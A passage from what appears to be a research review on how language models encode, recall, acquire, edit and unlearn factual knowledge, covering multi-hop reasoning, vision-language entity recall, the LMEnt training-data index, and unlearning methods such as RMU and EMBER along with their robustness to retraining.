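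In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), Subramani reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle roughly four or five hops in an informal test with 24 prompts, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, a model that passes its representations through the same layers more than once, and suggests that this gives it repeated access to facts stored in early layers. Back-patching does something similar manually.

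Looping alone may not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small models on invented facts and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A looped transformer and a standard one both answered almost none of the questions correctly. Two versions of a new design answered them almost perfectly by passing the bridge entity to the second loop as an input token, but only when trained to predict just the answer. When the new design was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

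### The same entity in a picture

A picture can also create a two-hop problem, because the model has to recognise the entity before it can recall anything about it. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built the PopVQA dataset to study this in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. The dataset contains 15,395 entity-image pairs, mostly showing celebrities, but also landmarks, paintings and brand logos.

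The researchers first showed a model each image and asked it to name the subject. They kept only the entities it named correctly, so that a failure to recognise someone would not count as a failure to recall facts. Then they asked each question twice, once with the name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and once with a photograph ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?").

| Model | Entities recognised | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with image | Drop |
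|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 925 | 0.453 | 0.276 | 0.177 |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B (SigLIP) | 660 | 0.377 | 0.201 | 0.176 |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B (CLIP) | 844 | 0.378 | 0.216 | 0.163 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 1,286 | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 0.476 | 0.433 | 0.043 |

SigLIP and CLIP turn the image into representations the language model can use. LLaVA-1.5 7B had the largest drop, about 18 percentage points, which was nearly two fifths of its accuracy, when it was given a picture of an entity it could name. When the researchers asked for a spouse, parent, sibling or child, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, as if the model had identified that person but not gone on to recall the relative.

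To find where the model moves an entity's identity from the image tokens to the text tokens, the researchers replaced the representations of one image's tokens with those of another's, one layer at a time, and asked the model who was pictured. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, replacing them at any layer up to 14 always made the model name the entity in the other image. Replacing them stopped changing the answer at around layer 20 of 32, by which point the model had already moved the identity to the text tokens. The researchers argue that this leaves too few layers for recalling facts about the entity.

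One of their results complicates this explanation. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, some entities were recognisable from image representations in the first five layers. The drop was slightly larger for these entities, at 0.182 compared with 0.154 in the CLIP version and 0.183 compared with 0.170 in the SigLIP version. It should have been smaller if late recognition were the whole problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity was available early but still did not reach the text tokens in time.

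Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found further support for the role of timing. Of the 14 models they tested, 11 were less accurate with images than with text. Probes could identify the pictured object in early layers in two models whose accuracy dropped little or not at all, but only in later layers in three LLaVA models whose accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers then copied early MLP outputs into each LLaVA model from the text-only model it was built on. This recovered 35% of the difference in accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions and 13% with back-patching.

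Using images does not always cause the drop. Google's Gemma 3 models had none, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B did better with images than its text-only counterpart did with names (53% against 49%). Letting a model reason in writing also helped in most cases. For example, it raised Pixtral Large's accuracy with images from 56% to 71%.

### Whether recoverable information counts as knowledge

These measurements may not prove that the models know the facts, since a trained probe may itself contribute to the results. Gekhman and colleagues raise the related concern that a probe may detect the model's uncertainty about a wrong answer, which doesn't require the model to know the right one. They reduced this risk by making the probe rank many answers to the same question, but the ranking still depends on a tool that the model doesn't use. KEEN's scores are even weaker evidence because they don't refer to any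 particular fact.

Patching is a better reply because it doesn't need a trained reader. In back-patching, the representation and the layers that process it come from the same model reading the same prompt, so if the model then writes "Yoko Ono", the researchers did not supply her name. The same is true when Gottesman and Geva patch the fine-tuned LLaMA2 into itself. Their test with the original model is less convincing on this point because the original's last layers may contribute knowledge that the fine-tuned model has lost.

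Even so, the researchers help the model by using the right answer to decide which patch succeeded. The advantage is small with four layers to choose from but large with 496 pairs. The patching results therefore show that the model contains enough to produce the answer under some intervention, but not that it can produce the answer unaided.

Other tests avoid choosing layers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), researchers give the model only the first token of the right answer and see whether it can supply the rest. As a control, they try the first tokens of wrong answers that are equally likely under the model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for the right answers it occasionally gives, which turns facts it rarely states into ones it recalls reliably. This training needs an occasional right answer, so it would help little with the facts in *Inside-Out*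 that never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

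## How facts are learned, edited and removed

KEEN, *Hopping Too Late* and PopVQA all examine models that are already trained. To study how a model acquires a fact, researchers also need to know how often and when the fact appeared in the training text. Searching the text for a name is unreliable. A passage about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues built *LMEnt* to address this problem.

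### Labelling the training text

The training text is English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens. The researchers labelled about 400 million mentions of entities, each with the entity's unique Wikidata identifier.

In the Wikipedia article on the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, an editor had linked the words "Buffalo Bills" to the team's page, so the hyperlink supplied the label. But editors usually link only the first mention in an article. For other names, the researchers used entity linking, in which a program picks the entity that best fits the surrounding text. In a sentence about a company based in Buffalo, New York, it picked the city with a confidence of 0.98. For indirect mentions, they used coreference resolution, which groups expressions that refer to the same thing. It grouped "Buffalo Bills" with "the team" and with the "Buffalo" in "his Buffalo tenure", which refers to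 the team, not the city.

The researchers then cut the articles into 10.5 million passages, taking care not to split any mention, and recorded the training step at which each passage appeared. A search for an entity therefore returns the passages that mention it and the steps at which the model processed them. The model never receives the labels.

They trained 12 models, one for each combination of three sizes (170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters) and four lengths of training (one, two, four and six passes through the text). They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for a total of about 4,000 checkpoints.

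Gottesman and her colleagues tested LMEnt's search on 1,000 entities and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge up to 100 of the retrieved passages for each. LMEnt found more correct passages than one rival method for 80.4% of entities, and more than the strongest rival for about 66%. The paper's abstract describes the first figure as an improvement over existing tools of "as much as 80.4%", but it doesn't measure how many more correct passages LMEnt found. Adding an entity's other names to an ordinary text search made the results worse, apparently because so many of those names are ambiguous.

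Overall, the models answered only 7.4% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 8.7% for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. But on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text, the models reached 66%, about the same as Pythia's 67%, after far less training.

### Which facts the models learn

Accuracy on a question depended most closely on how many passages mentioned both the subject and the answer. This count predicted accuracy better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page, the usual measure in earlier research. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer ones.

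The researchers also tested a 1B model every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong at the start of an interval and right at the end, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. Both learning and forgetting were more common for frequent facts. Frequent facts may be forgotten more often partly because the model knows more of them to begin with. Summed over all intervals, forgetting came to 5.2% among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, and learning came to 8% among those that appeared in ten or fewer. Learning also peaked at different times for different types of fact, between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for facts about religions and between 80,000 and 100,000 for facts about countries.

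Wording also seems to matter. Among very frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had more often appeared in passages that named both entities explicitly, as in "Donald Trump" rather than "he" or "the 47th president". The rarest facts showed no such difference, because nearly all their passages used explicit names.

These are correlations in small models, and the researchers suggest testing the last one by replacing indirect mentions with names and training again. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training text to study a different skill. They trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the name that had appeared more often, in this case France. When the researchers made all countries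 appear about equally often, this tendency weakened and the models learned to compare areas sooner. The learning phases came in the same order in the open OLMo-2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes.

### Changing a fact in the prompt

The researchers used in-context editing to test how easily a false statement could override what a model had learned. A typical prompt was "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and the edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome". They used questions that the 1B model had answered correctly at some checkpoint, with up to 50 false answers for each. Every false answer was of the right type and had appeared with the subject somewhere in the training text.

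At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, 58% to 78% of the edits succeeded. The model had learned few facts by then, so it may have been repeating the answer it had just been given. After about one pass through the text, it had become resistant to edits of facts whose subject and original answer often appeared together. Facts whose subject and answer appeared together less often remained easier to edit, though the success rate for these edits fell after the first pass, partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again at the end.

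Edits also succeeded more often when the false answer had rarely appeared with the subject. This may be surprising, because a model trained on many texts that mention France and Rome together should be more likely to produce "Rome" after "France". Perhaps the model already associates the two through some other relation, which interferes with the edit.

Facts whose answers had flipped between right and wrong during training were easier to edit in the final model. If most of these facts are weakly associated, this may be the same effect measured differently.

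In-context editing leaves the weights alone, so the edit disappears with the prompt. Weight editing changes the model itself, so that it gives the new answer without the false statement in front of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, define the difference between weight editing and unlearning by the answer a model f should give to a question x:

- after editing, f(x) = y*, where y* is the new answer
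- after unlearning, f(x) ≠ y, where y is the old answer

Editing and unlearning should both leave answers to all other questions unchanged. Li and colleagues point out that editing becomes unlearning when the new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know". They tried this on 40 real-world facts in Llama 2 7B. With an editing method called AlphaEdit, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell to 0.08 on the facts they wanted to remove and was 0.69 on those they wanted to keep. The model had scored 0.82 before the edit. The best-balanced conventional unlearning method in their comparison scored 0.30 on the facts to remove and 0.62 on those to keep.

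### Why a wrong answer may not prove removal

By that definition, a model that refuses to answer has unlearned the fact, even if it still encodes it. The argument for a stricter test runs as follows:

1. A model can encode a fact that it no longer states. Gottesman and Geva conclude this from their fine-tuning experiment, in which patching brought back lost answers.
2. A wrong answer or a refusal therefore doesn't prove that an unlearning method has removed a fact. This is an inference from their result. They fine-tuned the model to add knowledge, and the lost answers were a side effect.
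3. Unlearning methods do in fact leave knowledge behind. Gottesman's papers don't test this, so the evidence has to come from others.
4. Tests of unlearning should therefore examine the inside of the model as well as its answers. This too goes beyond what Gottesman's papers establish.

Geva's group has provided evidence for the third step. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied vocabulary projection to the weights of two open models and found hundreds of "concept vectors", lists of numbers in the weights that each encode one concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge when the model ran. Directly deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover. Hong and colleagues conclude that researchers testing unlearning should check a model's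 weights as well as its answers.

Suppressing a fact may be enough if a company only wants unlearning to stop its chatbot from repeating someone's address, and nobody else can alter the model. Suppression offers weaker protection when others can download the weights and train the model further.

Internal checks that rely on probes share their usual limits. KEEN, for example, might help show that a model has lost knowledge of an entity in general, but not that it has lost a particular fact.

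### Whether it helps to know where a fact is

If knowledge remains in the weights, the obvious remedy is to find and change those weights. Meng and colleagues took this approach with ROME, which edits a fact by changing one MLP layer. They chose the layer using the noise-and-restore experiments that had traced facts to the middle layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the reasoning fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used tracing to measure how strongly each layer's MLP contributed to recalling each one, and then edited the facts at different layers with ROME. At ROME's usual layer, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger measured contribution from that layer (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

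ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But they found the same pattern with other editing methods and other measures of success. Their result mainly concerns replacing one answer with another, which is easier than removing the fact. An edit might replace an answer by overriding a fact stored elsewhere.

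In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) distinguish the MLPs that look up a fact from the later components that extract it for the answer. They hypothesise that edits should target the lookup, because if the fact still enters the hidden representations, someone may find another way to extract it.

Two further studies avoided having to locate facts by deciding in advance where to put them. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models facts about invented authors while allowing only a random 10% of the vectors in the MLPs' second weight matrices to change. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. With four unlearning methods, the choice of vectors made no significant difference to the balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest.

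In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), including *LMEnt* co-author Marius Mosbach, reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They taught models the personal details of invented people, storing each group's details in a separate 5% of the weights they had set aside for this. They then scored how well the changes made by three leading unlearning methods matched the correct weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the 1B model, the best method scored 0.515. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, as expected, and fewer of the addresses it removed came back after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the best of the three leading methods was equally robust to further training.

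These results are compatible. Lee and colleagues judged success by the model's output straight after unlearning, and on that measure one of the ordinary methods in *LACUNA* also did almost as well as the one given the location. Location may matter more for whether a fact stays removed. But the method that Boglioni and colleagues gave the location to also had a different training objective from the other methods, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location as cleanly.

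### Recent work on removal

Most removal methods change the MLPs. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that these methods overlook the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" carries information about Harry Potter, a model may need little further training to recover what it lost from its MLPs. Gottesman gave feedback on the paper, according to its acknowledgements.

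Their method, EMBER, breaks each embedding down into a sum of features that it shares with other tokens. It picks out the features found mostly in tokens from text about the chosen topic, and a language model checks that they fit. It then subtracts them:

new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the topic's features in it)

The number δ sets the strength of the edit. Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 topics in two models, alone and combined with methods that change the MLPs. Of these methods, RMU trains a model to produce random representations for text on the topic, CRISP trains it to suppress features that the topic activates, and SNMF removes such features directly from the MLP weights. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed topics. Accuracy was 84.4% before removal, and guessing would give 25%.

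| Method | After removal | After further training on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU alone appears to remove knowledge of a topic almost completely until the model trains on that topic again. Adding EMBER changed RMU's score little before this retraining but a lot after it, which supports judging removal by more than the model's immediate answers.

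The edits are narrow, changing at most 174 tokens per topic in Llama. After Harry Potter was removed, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry. But with EMBER added, Llama's accuracy on related topics fell from 92.4% to between 76% and 82%. On questions without answer choices, the model's accuracy on the removed topics was also higher when CRISP was combined with EMBER, at 10.8% compared with 4.8% for CRISP alone.

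Another approach is to prepare for removal while training the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with a small part of the model reserved for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, they switched that part off so that the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

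The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to its original performance on biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. This was about as robust as leaving biology out of the training text altogether. The method needed 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text. Developers also have to choose the topic before training, so the method can't be used on a model that already exists.

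In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used the same training technique to find out why removing some knowledge damages other knowledge. They trained six models of this size on Wikipedia, applying the technique for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. The more steps they used it for, the more the models' representations of biology differed from those of other subjects. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, leaving the reserved weights in place.

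Under two of the three methods, including RMU, the models with the most separate representations lost about four times less performance on other subjects for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, they lost only 1.3 times less, and the differences were within the margin of error. The text and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the result. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training technique may have changed other things besides the separation of subjects.

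### Tracing a fact back to the training text

How easily a fact can be removed also depends on the text the model learned it from. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on invented biographies and then tried to remove some of the facts. Removal was harder when the model had learned those facts from several paraphrases. When a single passage mixed them with facts worth keeping, it was harder still to remove them without losing the others. Wu and colleagues could not check whether this also holds for facts from a model's original training, partly because they lacked access to existing models' training data.

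With LMEnt, a researcher can look up every passage that mentions both France and Paris, find the training steps at which those passages appeared, and compare checkpoints from before and after. This shows which of the passages the model had been trained on by the time it first named Paris as France's capital. But proving that a particular passage taught the model this fact would require training it again without that passage.

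The labelling method could work on text outside Wikipedia. Hyperlinks are rare there, but entity linking alone did nearly as well as hyperlinks alone in the search tests. Labelling Wikipedia took five days on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Current models train on more than 10 trillion tokens, nearly 3,000 times as much text. Labelling that much at the same rate would take about 11 days on 10,000 such processors, which a large AI company could afford. Outside researchers could do it only for models whose developers publish the training text and the order in which the model processed it.
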